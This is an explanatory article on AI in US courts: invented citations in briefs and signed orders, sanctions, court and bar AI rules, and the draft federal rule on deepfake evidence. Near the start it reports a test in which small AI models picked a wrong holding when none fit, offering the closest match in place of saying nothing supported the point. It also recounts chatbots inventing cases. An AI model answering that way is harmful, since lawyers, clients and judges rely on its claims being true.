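GPT-5.1 is a year old, and Demir tested several newer models in October 2026. Each model read a passage from a court opinion and chose which of several holdings the cited case stood for. In 1,670 of the 5,314 passages, Demir had replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, so the right answer was "none of these". Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash still picked a wrong holding 38% of the time, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna 67%, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 81%. These are small, cheap models, and Demir ran them with little reasoning and no access to a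 case database, so a good legal AI tool should do better. But the test shows how a model that can't find support for a point may offer the closest match instead, which is a serious risk for a lawyer who wants a case that fits the client's argument exactly.

Software may be more useful for checking citations than for supplying them. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real appeal briefs and had GPT-5 look for them with search tools. It found 84% of the errors overall and 95% of the altered quotations, so such a check would have had a good chance of catching Howe's. However, judging by the overall scores, only about 41% of its warnings were correct. Half of the excerpts contained planted errors. A careful lawyer's brief would contain fewer errors, so an even larger share of the warnings would be false alarms.

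Yew is therefore probably right that wholly invented cases will become rarer among lawyers who use good tools. The mistakes that remain will be harder to notice, because a quick search will show that the cited case exists. Most people in Charlotin's US data have no lawyer, so they are unlikely to pay for Westlaw or Lexis.

### Why Campos never sanctioned a lawyer

An audience member asked the panel whether courts had the right tools to punish people who misuse AI. Campos thought the existing tools worked, but "I've never sanctioned a lawyer, although I could have a number of times," she said, according to the Daily Journal. She knew that a lawyer she punished could file a complaint against her with the Commission on Judicial Performance, "whether it was valid or not", and she didn't want the headache. She also didn't want to antagonize someone enough that they would come after her. Her philosophy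 was to show grace and believe in karma.

Campos meant only that even a baseless complaint is a burden, not that the Commission, which Yew once chaired, treats judges unfairly. She also didn't say that any of the lawyers she spared had misused AI. If she still handles felony arraignments, she probably sees few long briefs.

Her reasoning makes sense for an individual judge, but it weakens deterrence overall. A judge who sanctions a lawyer has to hold a hearing, write an order and perhaps answer a complaint, while much of the benefit goes to other judges who will see that lawyer's next brief. A judge with 130 cases that day has even less reason to impose sanctions.

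Suppose a lawyer charges $300 an hour and needs five minutes to check each of the 20 citations in a brief. Checking them all takes 100 minutes, worth $500. A $3,000 penalty, the median in Vaquill's count, outweighs that only if the lawyer expects to pay it more than once for every six unchecked briefs. Most unchecked briefs won't contain an error that anyone notices, and some judges who notice one will let it go. Lawyers also risk embarrassment, angry clients and suspension, and these risks probably deter them more than the fines do.

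The judges in *Whiting* concluded from the "continuous stream" of cases that smaller fines had failed. They may be right, but the number of cases could also grow if many more lawyers started using AI, even if each lawyer became more careful. Nobody can tell which explanation is right without knowing how many briefs lawyers now write with AI. The likelihood of a penalty may matter as much as its size, since lawyers would be less willing to risk a modest penalty that every judge imposed than a large one that few did.

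Campos's approach also affects every count in this debate. If a judge ignores a false citation, or scolds the lawyer in court and moves on, there is usually no written decision for Charlotin to find. His database explicitly does not cover all fake citations. UNC Law Library similarly notes that researchers see only the lawyers who got caught and whose judges wrote about it.

The gap is probably widest in state courts. They receive the vast majority of the country's cases but accounted for only about a third of the US entries in June. This is partly because many state cases, such as traffic tickets, involve no legal briefs, and state trial court orders are often hard to find online. But state judges also have fewer clerks to check citations, and many must stand for election. If many of them think as Campos does, the low state numbers reflect judges' reluctance to act more than lawyers' care.

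## What happens when invented citations reach a judge's order?

A false citation in a brief can mislead a judge, and if it ends up in an order, it becomes part of a ruling that people have to obey. Campos told the Stanford audience about a California order, drafted by one party's lawyer and signed by a court commissioner, that contained two false citations. The organizers had also asked the panel to discuss two federal orders in which the judges' own staff introduced the errors.

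### From a Reddit article to a court order

The California case that Saxena called "Campos v. Munoz" is *In re Domestic Partnership of Torres Campos and Munoz*. The order came from Judge Campos's court in San Diego. Despite the shared surnames, nothing suggests that the parties are related to Judge Campos or to the commissioner, Lizbet Munoz.

The State Bar of California's *Is the Use of AI a Choice?* reprints the appeal judges' opinion of March 5, 2026, which traces the invented citations from document to document. Joan Pablo Torres Campos ended his domestic partnership with Leslie Ann Munoz in 2022. Two years later, Torres asked for shared custody of their dog, Kyra. Munoz's cousin, the lawyer Roxanne Chung Bonar, represented her for free. Bonar relied on *Marriage of Twigg*, supposedly a 1984 ruling of the California Supreme Court, and *Marriage of Teegarden*, supposedly an appeal ruling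 from 1995. Neither ruling exists. The citation for *Twigg* leads to a criminal case, and the real *Teegarden*, from 1986, is about spousal support for a man with lupus.

| Document | Who wrote it | False cases in it |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit article on pet custody | A blogger, "Sassafras Patterdale" | *Twigg* |
| Letter refusing to share the dog | Bonar | *Twigg* and *Teegarden* |
| Declaration (a party's written statement to the court) | Munoz | *Twigg* |
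| Proposed order | Torres's lawyer | Both |
| Signed order | Commissioner Munoz | Both |
| Two filings in the appeal court | Bonar | Both, with new false details in the second |

After a hearing in September 2024, the commissioner refused to order visits and told Torres's lawyer to submit a proposed order, a draft ruling that one party's lawyer writes for the judge to sign. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Appeals Court Upholds Trial Court Order That Cited Hallucinated Cases* notes that this is common in some trial courts. The lawyer's draft, which ruled against her own client, cited the two fake cases. The hearing had no court reporter, so it's unclear why she included them. The commissioner approved the draft as matching the oral ruling, which suggests that the cases may have come up at the hearing, but the lawyer could also have taken them from Bonar's letter.

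In August 2025, the appeal judges dismissed Torres's appeal because he hadn't filed an opening brief. His side first told a court that the cases were fake in his second request to reinstate the appeal. Bonar called the accusation "baseless", accused the other side of incompetence, and supplied a date and two more citations for *Twigg*, all of them false. She didn't admit that *Twigg* didn't exist until the judges ordered her to produce a copy. She said that because the citations were in the trial court's official record, she had assumed someone had already checked them.

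In *Citation Laundering*, James Mixon (2026), an attorney at another California appeal court, describes how each document made the fake case look more official to the next reader. The title aptly compares this to money laundering. By the time Bonar defended *Twigg* on appeal, she could point to a signed court order that relied on it.

AI's role is less certain than the press coverage suggests. The judges thought AI had apparently produced *Teegarden*, and Bonar conceded that it might have produced the extra details about *Twigg*. But nobody has established whether the blogger got *Twigg* from a chatbot.

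### Why the order survived

The appeal judges had "no difficulty" finding that a court abuses its discretion when it relies in material part on fictional cases. They upheld the order anyway, because Torres's lawyer had drafted it and hadn't objected to the citations, so Torres had forfeited the right to challenge them on appeal. The judges also refused to consider his proposed test for pet custody, since without a record of the hearing they couldn't tell what he had argued there.

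The forfeiture rule gives lawyers a reason to report errors while the trial judge can still fix them. Without it, a lawyer who noticed a fake case could stay silent, wait for the ruling and use the error to overturn a loss. But Torres bore the consequences, and he could hardly have known that his lawyer needed to look up the cases. It is also uncomfortable that an order that relies on fictional law remains in force.

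The judges fined Bonar $5,000, about three times what the same court had imposed in two recent cases, because she had kept defending *Twigg* and never fully explained the new details. The fine went to the court and each side bore its own costs on appeal, so Torres's side, which had exposed the fake cases, recovered nothing.

### Did the judges reprimand the commissioner?

According to Saxena, Campos said that the appeal court had "reprimanded" the trial judge and warned judges that signing unchecked AI work is "grounds for discipline". The opinion supports neither statement. Justice Martin Buchanan wrote that the family court had erred and that both courts and parties must verify the citations in every order. He also acknowledged that trial courts often have to rely on the parties to write orders. He didn't criticize the commissioner personally or mention judicial discipline, and the only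 disciplinary referral concerned Bonar.

In a footnote, Buchanan and his colleagues recommended that the Judicial Council consider rules on checking citations, particularly in orders that parties draft. On March 13 they added that California's existing standard for judges who use AI appears to cover only AI use by judges and their own staff. Their statement that it is "equally important" for judges who don't use AI to verify the citations in proposed orders is only advice. In an article published the same day, Mixon assumed that the standard did cover orders drafted by lawyers. The judges' reading carries more weight, and under it the standard would not cover this error.

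Campos may have been describing a practical warning that Saxena's summary made sound like a rule. Other judges also took the case seriously. In *Don't sign blind* (2026), Bernard Barmann, a California trial judge, argues that judges now share responsibility for verifying the law they rely on. The Daily Journal's *Bench & Bar* (2026) summarizes the danger for judges as "institutional and appellate risk", which is much milder than discipline. Under California's code of judicial ethics, a legally incorrect decision isn't in itself a violation, although a judge who regularly signed orders without reading them might be at greater risk of discipline. The commissioner has since become a Superior Court judge, according to the Daily Journal's *Commissioner, now judge, approved order with fake AI case citations* (2026).

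### A warning the judge ignored

A timely objection can save an appeal even if it doesn't persuade the trial judge. In the California Court of Appeal's *H. C. v. Contreras* (2026), a mother had asked a Fresno County court for a restraining order to protect her son from his father. After four days of evidence, the father's lawyer filed a closing brief that cited a nonexistent 2005 case. The brief also wrongly claimed that abuse must put someone in fear of imminent serious injury. The statute lists four kinds of abuse, and any one is enough.

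The mother's lawyer pointed out both mistakes before Judge Irene Luna ruled. Luna ruled for the father anyway, in a decision that reproduced the faulty passages almost word for word, including a missing space after a section symbol. The decision replaced the mother's first name with "Mother" and dropped the word "objectively" from one sentence, so someone had apparently edited the text without acting on the warning.

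On May 28, 2026, the appeal judges reversed the decision, citing *Torres Campos*, and sent the case to a different trial judge. The contrast between the cases is imperfect because Luna had also misread the statute and hadn't answered the mother's request for a statement of decision, a formal explanation of the ruling. The opinion never mentions AI, and it is unpublished, so courts and parties generally can't rely on it in other cases.

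The mother won her appeal and her court costs, but by then more than 17 months had passed since the tentative ruling. The new judge still had to decide whether the boy needed protection. The appeal judges quoted the rules on lawyers' honesty but didn't penalize the father's lawyer.

### A prosecutor's draft in a murder case

Much more was at stake in Georgia, where Hannah Payne is serving life plus 13 years for murder and other crimes. FindLaw's *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State* reproduces the state Supreme Court's decision of May 5, 2026. Deborah Leslie, an assistant district attorney, had used AI to draft her briefs against a new trial and the proposed order denying one, and she hadn't checked the citations. The trial judge's order contained at least nine citations that were nonexistent or didn't support the point, and Leslie later identified 12 more bad authorities in her trial briefs.

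When the justices asked about the order at oral argument, Leslie said she didn't believe the citations had been in the version she submitted. She acknowledged the AI drafting only in a written response a week after the justices demanded an explanation. They suspended her from practicing before them for six months and vacated the order, without deciding whether Payne deserved a new trial. They also barred both sides' lawyers from writing the replacement.

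That last instruction addresses a weakness in proposed orders. The lawyer who drafts one wants the ruling to be as strong as possible, and the judge may read it less skeptically than a brief because it looks finished. Trial judges in Georgia also had a warning from earlier in 2025, when a Georgia appeal court reversed a divorce ruling over citations to fake cases, as Schlegel recounts in *Judges Using AI Wrongly Is Not Just a Problem*.

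### Errors from the judges' own staff

In the two federal cases the organizers chose, the parties hadn't supplied the false material. On July 20, 2025, Judge Henry Wingate in Jackson, Mississippi, issued a temporary restraining order (a short-term emergency order) blocking a state law against diversity, equity and inclusion programs in public schools. The order named plaintiffs and defendants who weren't in the case, misquoted the state law and cited a nonexistent case, according to Insurance Journal (2025). The ABA Journal's *After second federal judge withdraws error-riddled ruling, litigants seek explanation* adds that the order referred to nonexistent declarations by four people.

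Both sides noticed the errors, and two days later the state attorney general's office consulted the plaintiffs and asked Wingate to correct the order, the Clarke County Tribune reported. Wingate replaced it but at first refused to say what had gone wrong. He explained in October, in a reply to Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee. Wingate (2025) said that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to "synthesize publicly available information on the docket", and that an early draft had then gone onto the docket by mistake, without the usual review.

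Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey had a similar explanation for his opinion of June 30, 2025, in which he refused to dismiss a lawsuit by investors against the drug company CorMedix. On July 22 the company's lawyers sent him a list of errors, which Grassley (2025) summarized in his letter to Neals. The opinion attributed two statements to the defendants that weren't in the sources it cited, and other quotations didn't appear in the rulings they supposedly came from. It also described earlier judges as refusing to dismiss cases that they had in fact dismissed. That mistake was especially serious because it made the precedents on the question Neals was deciding look more favorable to the investors than they were.

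Neals (2025) wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research, which violated both his chambers' policy and the school's. He withdrew the opinion on July 23, the same day Wingate replaced his own order, and issued a new one with the same result on August 19. Neals told the Senate that the quick withdrawal had prevented irreparable harm. He did withdraw the opinion quickly after the lawyers complained, but it had already been on the docket for more than three weeks when they did.

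The two letters, dated a day apart, contain several nearly identical sentences, including one that calls the document "a draft that should have never been docketed", so the judges may have had the same help writing them. Neither judge explained how an unreviewed draft got onto the docket. Docketing an unreviewed draft is the more worrying failure, because any kind of mistake could get through that way.

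Wingate said the errors didn't affect the "core legal reasoning", but a misquotation of the law he was blocking is hard to separate from the reasoning. A clerk who asked the tool only for a summary of the docket also shouldn't have received declarations that weren't on it. The tool may have invented them, or the clerk may have relied on it for more than Wingate knew.

Grassley thanked both judges for answering but didn't accept their focus on their staff. In a speech published by the Senate Judiciary Committee, he argued that a lawyer can't excuse a bad brief by blaming a paralegal, and that judges' names go on their orders.

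The judges chose different remedies. Wingate now has a second law clerk review every draft independently before he sees it, and staff print every cited case from Westlaw and attach the copies. Neals put his ban on generative AI in writing. Other judges and law professors told Bloomberg Law that courts would gain more by embracing the technology. Wingate's remedy looks stronger, because a reviewer can catch a mistake whether AI or a clerk made it. Neals's intern had already broken an unwritten ban, and a written one doesn't help anyone detect a violation. Printed cases wouldn't expose an invented declaration, though, so the second clerk also has to compare the draft with the case file.

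### Corrected orders and the public record

Wingate and Neals both removed the faulty documents from public view. Wingate's replacement was stamped as filed on July 20, although he had dated and signed it July 22, according to the ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties*. A separate docket entry on July 23 recorded the switch. Someone who read only the new order could think it had been in force from the start, although Mississippi had been under an order with different text for three days.

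The attorney general's office asked Wingate to post both versions so that the docket would be complete. He refused on August 1. He later told the Senate that a flawed order left on the record would be confusing, and that people without lawyers might cite it. Neals gave the same reason. It's a fair concern, especially now that AI tools search court records. But a court can address it by marking every page of the old order "withdrawn", which warns readers without hiding what the judge issued.

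Both documents remained available after their removal because lawyers had attached copies to their own filings. A self-represented litigant might not have thought to save a copy. Both judges said their clerks' offices were also keeping copies under the courts' retention rules, but a copy in an office is much less useful to the public than one on the docket.

Grassley wrongly complained that Neals's August opinion didn't mention the withdrawn one. Neals pointed to footnote 13, which disclosed that the court had "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion" and withdrawn it. The footnote, as Neals quoted it, mentioned neither the false quotations nor ChatGPT, so readers couldn't learn from it why the draft was unreliable.

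The *Torres Campos* judges changed their own opinion much more openly. In a separate order dated March 13, they identified the page and footnote, quoted the words they added, and confirmed that the result was the same. A judge replacing an entire order would need a longer explanation, but could follow the same method in a paragraph.

### Discipline of judges

Before Wingate and Neals explained themselves, law professors told Law360 that neither judge was likely to face discipline (*Fed. Judges Unlikely To Face Discipline For Possible AI Use*). As of early December 2026, it seems that neither they nor the judicial officers in the California and Georgia cases had been publicly disciplined. The Georgia justices said their ruling didn't affect any proceedings the state's Judicial Qualifications Commission might bring. Complaints about judges are often confidential, so a private warning could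 have gone unreported.

Lawyers have faced much harsher penalties for similar mistakes. There is a good reason to treat judges' legal errors differently, since judges who feared punishment for a wrong ruling might decide cases less independently. That reason is weaker when a judge fails to check whether a case exists, because checking requires no legal judgment.

### Who should check?

Mixon answers that every lawyer who files a document and every judge who signs one is a checkpoint. If four people each checked a random half of all citations, only one fake in 16 would get past all of them. But people don't check at random. In *Torres Campos*, each person trusted the citation partly because someone else had already used it, and adding another signature to such a chain may only make the next person more trusting.

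The lawyer who files a document can check it with the least extra work, because that lawyer should have read the cases anyway. The check also happens before the hearing, so it doesn't depend on how busy the judge is. California's appeal courts already require lawyers to have "personally read and verified" every citation they file. But many litigants have no lawyer. Someone representing herself may believe a confident article, as Munoz did, and may not know how to look up a case. Asking the filer whether a case is real isn't enough either, since Bonar responded with more false details. Demanding a copy from an official reporter worked, and courts could require one for every case cited in a proposed order, much as Wingate now does with his clerks.

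The opponent has the strongest motive to look for mistakes, and opponents caught the errors in the Fresno, Mississippi and New Jersey cases. But their clients often pay for that work and may never recover the money. If neither side has a lawyer, a fake citation may well go unchallenged, and in a debt case where the defendant never responds, there is no active opponent. Even when someone objects, a judge with less than three minutes per case may miss the objection.

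The judge is the only one of the three who is present in every case, and the judge's signature gives the order its force. But judges have little time to check citations. Looking up even the two in Kyra's case could take longer than a whole hearing on one of Campos's busiest days. However, most short hearings end with a form, a date or a few findings, and need no case law. A judge can also cross out citations that an order doesn't need. The order about Kyra could have rested on the commissioner's findings and the statute on pets, and deleting the two cases would have taken seconds. A contested ruling on a hard legal question does need to cite authorities so that appeal judges can follow the reasoning, but it should get more than three minutes anyway.

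Software is best suited to the simplest check, whether a case with that name appears at the cited volume and page. This requires a database but no generative AI, and it should have flagged *Twigg*, *Teegarden* and the fake case in Fresno. It would work equally well on filings by people without lawyers, so it could help the judge when both sides represent themselves and neither can provide that help. Some courts use software for more than this. Christopher Patterson, the Florida chief judge, told Wu that judges there have AI analyze the parties' filings and report whether the law in them is good. That could expose a real case cited for the wrong point, but it is riskier because AI checkers miss some errors and raise many false alarms.

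A basic citation check would probably work best in the court's electronic filing system, where it would run automatically on every brief and proposed order. A second check could run before the court posts an order. Wingate's and Neals's chambers both had cite-checking software, but the drafts went onto the docket before that review. Someone would still have to act on a warning, and in Fresno the judge had a written one from the mother's lawyer.

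## Did AI reach the courts before the rules did?

AI did reach US courts before the rules did, but by April 2026 the rules for judges and lawyers who use it had largely caught up, at least in California. Saxena opened the press report on the panel by saying that AI was arriving "before the rules governing it". That is much truer of the rules on evidence than of the rules on how judges and lawyers use AI. Federal courts still have no rule written for deepfakes, or for AI output that a party offers as proof, and by November 2026 the effort to write such rules had nearly stalled. Yew said in the same report that courts had issued guidance faster than they had built the infrastructure to support it.

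### California's rule for courts and its advice for judges

California's model AI policy for courts dates from February 2025, according to *Rule and Standard for Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Court-Related Work* (Hill, 2025), a presentation by the chair of the state's judicial task force on AI. On July 18, 2025, the Judicial Council of California adopted a binding rule, 10.430, which took effect on September 1. Any court that didn't ban generative AI had to adopt its own policy by December 15, four months before the panel met.

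Each policy must keep confidential and personal information out of public AI systems. A system counts as public if anyone outside the court can see what the court enters or use it to train AI. Staff and judges must take reasonable steps to check AI material, correct its errors and remove biased or offensive content. The duty to disclose applies only when a work given to the public consists entirely of AI output, so including a single paragraph written by a human seems to be enough to avoid it.

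These policies apply to everything court staff do, but they only have to cover judges' work outside their "adjudicative role", such as writing a speech. For deciding cases, the council adopted Standard 10.80, which makes most of the same points with "should" instead of "must" and asks judges only to consider disclosing their AI use. California's rules of court treat such standards as nonbinding recommendations. The council probably treated judges differently to protect judicial independence, since court administrators can set terms for staff but shouldn't tell a judge how to decide a case.

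Campos's colleagues in San Diego were using AI for orders, testimony summaries and legal research. These are all part of deciding cases, so the instruction to check the output is only advice for them. But a research attorney who does the same work for one of these judges must check it, and so must an unpaid intern, because volunteers count as staff under the rule.

The standard also affects the child support checks that some of those judges ran on Claude, because it lists financial information among the things judges should keep out of public systems. Typing in two incomes and a percentage without names probably identifies nobody, but uploading a parent's tax return would go against the standard if the company could read the file or train on it.

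Neither text sets a penalty. A court can discipline an employee who breaks its policy, but a judge who ignores the standard risks discipline only if the conduct also violates the code of judicial ethics.

### Guidance for lawyers

According to Saxena, Yew said that the Judicial Council, the State Bar of California and the American Bar Association had all issued standards covering disclosure, bias and fees. But the council's rule and standard don't mention fees, since judges don't bill clients.

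The State Bar's practical guidance, from November 2023, does cover all three topics. It tells lawyers not to give a client's confidential information to an AI product that lacks adequate security, to check every citation before filing, and to consider telling clients that they use AI. Lawyers who bill by the hour can charge for the time they spend writing prompts and reviewing answers, but not for the time AI saves them. If a lawyer who charges $300 an hour uses AI to finish a four-hour job in one hour, the bill should be $300, not $1,200. The guidance explains how the existing conduct rules, which are binding, apply to AI, and it creates no new duties.

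The American Bar Association took a similar approach in Formal Opinion 512, published in July 2024. Under the opinion, lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what their AI tools can and can't do, and how closely they must check the output depends on the tool and the task. Before entering confidential information into a tool that learns from what users type, a lawyer needs the client's informed consent, and a standard sentence in the engagement letter isn't enough. The association is a voluntary body and can't discipline anyone, but state authorities often find its opinions persuasive because they interpret model rules that states have adapted into their own.

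Some of the binding rules were still in draft when Yew spoke. The State Bar of California was taking comments until May 4, 2026, on AI amendments to the conduct rules, and state legislators were considering SB 574, a bill on the use of AI by lawyers and arbitrators. Existing rules already let courts sanction a lawyer who filed an invented case, as happened in *Farris* and *Torres Campos*, but a rule that mentions AI can make the duty clearer.

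### Interim guidance for federal courts

On July 31, 2025, eight days after Wingate and Neals withdrew their faulty orders, the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts sent federal courts interim guidance written by a judiciary task force. Under the guidance, judges and staff may use AI, but they should not delegate core judicial functions such as deciding cases, and they should use extreme caution on new legal questions. They should independently verify all AI output, and they remain accountable for their work. The guidance also encourages each court to write its own policy, so the limits on judges may vary by district.

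The guidance still seemed to be interim in early December 2026. Misuse of AI was still among the most discussed topics at a meeting of judiciary leaders that September, according to Law360's *AI Flubs, More Secure PACER Get Judiciary Forum Spotlight*. Many judges have also set policies for their own chambers, and these probably affect a law clerk's daily work more than the national guidance, which leaves the details to each court.

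### Should judges make lawyers disclose AI use?

Individual judges can also regulate the people who appear before them through standing orders, which apply to every case on a judge's docket. Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, issued one of the first on AI in 2023, after two New York lawyers cited cases invented by ChatGPT. He required lawyers to certify either that they wouldn't use generative AI to draft filings or that a person would check the results against a traditional source. Araceli Martínez-Olguín, a federal judge in northern California, requires lead counsel to certify that they have personally verified any AI-generated content.

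A certificate reminds the lawyer to check at filing, when an error is still easy to fix. It also makes punishment simpler, because a judge can compare a false certificate with the brief and doesn't have to work out what the lawyer was thinking. It can also apply to self-represented litigants, who account for most of the US entries in Charlotin's database and aren't subject to lawyers' conduct rules.

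The main objection to requiring a certificate is that lawyers already vouch for their filings under Rule 11, so a separate certificate adds little. A lawyer careless enough to cite a case without reading it may sign the certificate without reading it too. The orders also vary from judge to judge, which makes extra work for lawyers who practice in many courts. The Fifth Circuit proposed a certificate for its appeals in late 2023 but dropped it in June 2024, after lawyers criticized it.

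"Using AI" is also increasingly hard to define. Judges in the Northwestern survey disagreed about what it means, and lawyers who search on Westlaw or Google may be just as unsure whether to disclose. Disclosure also becomes less informative as AI use spreads. If nine in ten filings carry a notice, the notice barely helps a judge choose which to check first. A certificate that every citation is real, however the lawyer found it, avoids both problems.

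The local rules of Yew's former court, the Santa Clara County Superior Court, are a sensible compromise. Anyone who files material certifies that it is accurate, and anyone who uses generative AI must check the output. Filers must disclose AI-made text, recordings or images only in ex parte material, which goes to the judge without the usual full response from the other side. Disclosure is most useful there because the opponent has the least chance to spot a mistake.

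| Source | Who it covers | What it asks for | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 10.430 | California courts that allow generative AI, their staff, and judges when they aren't deciding cases | A policy on privacy, accuracy, bias and limited disclosure | Each court |
| Standard 10.80 | California judges when deciding cases | Similar steps, as recommendations | Nobody directly |
| State Bar guidance | California lawyers | Confidentiality, checking and honest billing | The State Bar, through the existing conduct rules |
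| Formal Opinion 512 | Lawyers in states that follow the model rules | Competence, client consent and reasonable fees | State disciplinary authorities, through their own rules |
| Federal interim guidance | Federal judges and staff | Verification and no delegation of decisions | Mostly each court or judge |
| Standing orders | Anyone who files with that judge | Varies, often a certificate or disclosure | That judge, through sanctions |
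| Santa Clara local rule | Anyone who files in that court | Checking, plus disclosure in ex parte material | That court |

Yew was right about infrastructure. A court can quickly adopt language about "reasonable steps to verify", but following it takes trained people, suitable software and time. Many courts still offer no AI training, and some federal judges have hardly any approved tools. Standard 10.80 does not give a judge with 130 cases in a day any more time to follow it.

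### Fake evidence, and real evidence called fake

The rules on conduct depend on someone being able to check the AI's work. People can catch a fake citation by searching a database, but no database records what a witness said or what happened in a parking lot.

Yew said that one party may offer an AI-made video as real, or the other may dismiss a real video as AI-made. Mitchell, writing for a Berkeley law journal, draws the same distinction and notes that the second problem adds the cost of validating genuine evidence to litigation that is already slow and expensive.

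Yew's example of the first came from Alameda County, California. According to Saxena, Yew said that plaintiffs without a lawyer had repeatedly submitted a video of someone reciting an unavailable witness's words as if it were real testimony, and that the judge dismissed the case as a sanction. The case is very probably *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a housing dispute that Judge Victoria Kolakowski dismissed on September 9, 2025. Kolakowski concluded that the plaintiffs had used generative AI to imitate a real person, though Saxena's summary could also describe an actor reading a script. The witness in the video spoke in a monotone, and her face twitched and repeated its expressions. The plaintiffs asked Kolakowski to reconsider, arguing that she had only suspected the video was fake and hadn't proved it, but she refused in November.

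Dismissal is the harshest penalty available in a civil case because it ends even a valid claim. It seems proportionate here, because a judge can look up the law when a lawyer invents a citation but may have no other way to learn the facts that an invented witness misstates. The case is still weak evidence that judges can catch deepfakes in general, since this video was bad enough to notice and nobody counts the deepfakes that go undetected.

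The second problem, sometimes called the "liar's dividend," is that once people know video can be faked, a guilty person can deny a genuine recording. Criminal defendants have already tried this. According to the *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), members of the federal committee discussed a case in which a man claimed that a video of him committing a sexual assault was a deepfake. The court let the jury decide how much weight the video deserved.

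Judges have some defenses against such baseless claims. They can exclude evidence that would mainly confuse the jury. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), a federal appeals court approved a trial judge's refusal to let a defendant demonstrate how easily anyone can fake a text message, because nothing connected the demonstration to the messages in the case. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a federal court in New York set aside a defense verdict after the defense lawyer told the jury, without basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". These remedies require a judge who has time to supervise the lawyers. At a short family hearing with no lawyers or jury, the judge may just have to choose whom to believe.

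### A forged title with an official stamp

Yew's "bootstrapping" example, which the Daily Journal reported, works because an official certificate proves less than people tend to assume. Suppose a forger uses AI to produce a deed that transfers someone's house, with a convincing signature and notary stamp. The county recorder checks the document's form and files it without investigating whether the owner signed it. Anyone can then order a certified copy, but the certificate confirms only that the copy matches the document on file.

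Courts accept certified copies of public records without a witness because clerks would otherwise spend their days testifying about routine documents. California goes further for property. Under section 1600 of its Evidence Code, the record of a deed is initial proof that the people named in it signed and delivered it. If the deed was forged, the true owner can rebut that proof, but the burden is now on the owner rather than the forger.

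The invented *Twigg* case gained authority in a similar way as it passed from a blog post to a signed court order. Forged deeds are much older than AI, which mainly makes them cheaper and more convincing. By the time a certified copy of one reaches a judge, it looks like the most reliable exhibit in the case, so the best place to stop a forged deed is probably the recorder's office. The office could, for example, notify owners whenever someone files a document against their property.

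### Can anyone still spot a fake?

Yew told the audience that having a person review disputed video was "almost going to be worthless" because the technology would be so good. Two people from companies that build it made similar points to the federal evidence committee in Boston on October 15, 2026. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Devin Norder of Meta said people can't distinguish the output of recent models from authentic media. Shira Anderson of OpenAI didn't expect a scientific method for detecting AI images to exist in the future. Anderson added that there is no universal check because each company has its own watermarks, which are hidden marks that identify AI-made content.

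Both work on such labels, so they know the problem firsthand and have a professional interest in courts relying on labels. Labels also won't expose a forger who uses a tool that doesn't add them. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) put the company's warning in its headline, but the panel also included academic and government experts.

Yew's prediction is convincing if a judge only watches the video, but too pessimistic if the judge investigates where it came from. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts rules for the committee, has listed eight kinds of evidence that could suggest a fake. They include missing metadata, inconsistent timestamps, gaps in the record of who held the file, the absence of the original, and independent evidence that contradicts it. As Brinsa points out, at most two of the eight concern what a person could see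 or hear in the recording. For example, a forger could make a perfect video of a man in a bar without knowing that he was in a hospital that night.

### The draft deepfake rule

Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party offering a video needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what the party claims. Capra told the committee that a witness who recognizes the people on screen is enough, even if the other side has a credible argument that the video is a deepfake. The jury then decides whether the video is authentic.

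Draft Rule 901(c) would add two steps when a party claims that generative AI fabricated an item of evidence. First, the challenger would have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find the item fake, so a bare accusation would fail. If the challenger succeeded, the party offering the item would have to persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. A witness who recognizes the people in it wouldn't ordinarily be enough, since a good fake would fool that witness too. If the judge admitted the item, the challenger could still argue to the jury that it was fake.

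Capra gave two examples of cases the draft would change. A New York appeals court excluded a video as a possible deepfake, and a dissenting judge complained that the ruling would make every party prove its video was real. Under the draft, the challenger would first have to support the claim that the video was fake. A federal court in Virginia accepted a witness's testimony as enough to authenticate evidence despite a credible challenge, which the draft would ordinarily not allow.

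Elizabeth Shapiro, who represents the Justice Department on the committee, asked how anyone could make the first showing if deepfakes are undetectable. Capra pointed to indirect signs, such as which device a file came from. Furman, the federal judge who chairs the committee, raised the opposite worry, that a defendant might need only a sworn statement that he wasn't the person in the video. If that is enough, almost anyone can trigger the harder test and make real evidence more expensive to use. But if courts require more, a person with a real grievance and no money may never get past the first step.

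Shapiro also expected the rule to encourage deepfake claims, delay trials and force the government to hire experts routinely. She doubted that judges would be better than juries at detecting fakes. Other members argued that courts have always dealt with forgeries and that offering fake evidence is already a crime. Furman thought deepfakes were different because they are easy to make and hard to detect, and because jurors struggle to disregard a recording of someone doing something.

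Limiting the rule to generative AI creates another problem. The owner in Yew's forged deed example may be certain that the signature is false without knowing whether the forger used ChatGPT, Photoshop or a pen. Under the draft, the owner would need evidence of AI fabrication to get the stronger protection, although the harm is the same whatever the tool. Furman suggested covering every kind of fake, which would also avoid having to define generative AI. Capra was reluctant because that would change settled law on matters such as social media posts.

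### How common are deepfake disputes?

The Federal Judicial Center, the judiciary's research arm, surveyed all federal trial judges in early 2026. Of the 931 who responded (45%), only 15 (1.6%) had encountered a deepfake challenge. Among those who hadn't, 82% said they would require some initial showing before looking into such a claim, as the draft rule would, and a narrow majority wanted the rules amended.

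The survey counted challenges rather than fakes, so it missed any deepfakes that nobody questioned. One response described a defendant who pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice for fabricating audio or video that had led to another person's indictment. The fabrication came up in court only at the defendant's sentencing. Brinsa traced the case to Texas, where a confidential informant had supplied the material, but nobody has established that AI produced it.

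State courts may see more of these disputes. According to Brinsa, a Virginia state judge has called family cases a hotbed for fabricated images. That is plausible because former partners often have many photographs and voice recordings of each other, and the hearing may come down to one person's word against the other's.

### University experts on call

Yew compared her proposed bank of university experts to the panels of experts that judges in family and criminal courts can already call on. The experts would work for the court instead of being hired by each side, so a wealthy party couldn't win just by paying for a more persuasive expert.

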